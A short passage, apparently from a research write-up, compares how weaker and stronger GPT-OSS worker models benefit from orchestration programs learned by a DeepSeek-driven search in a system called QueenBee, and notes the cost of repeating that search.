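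GPT-OSS workers did better with the program from the DeepSeek search than with the one from their own model's search. A developer could therefore pay for a strong planner once and run its program with cheaper workers. This is easier with a program than with Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, because the orchestrator's way of dividing work is part of the model's weights.

The stronger workers gained less from a better program (at most 17 points, compared with 46 for the weaker workers), partly because they started much closer to a perfect score. A newer model may therefore have less need of a learned structure than the model it replaces. The surest way to find out is to repeat the search, which for QueenBee is equivalent to running about 88 ordinary tasks.
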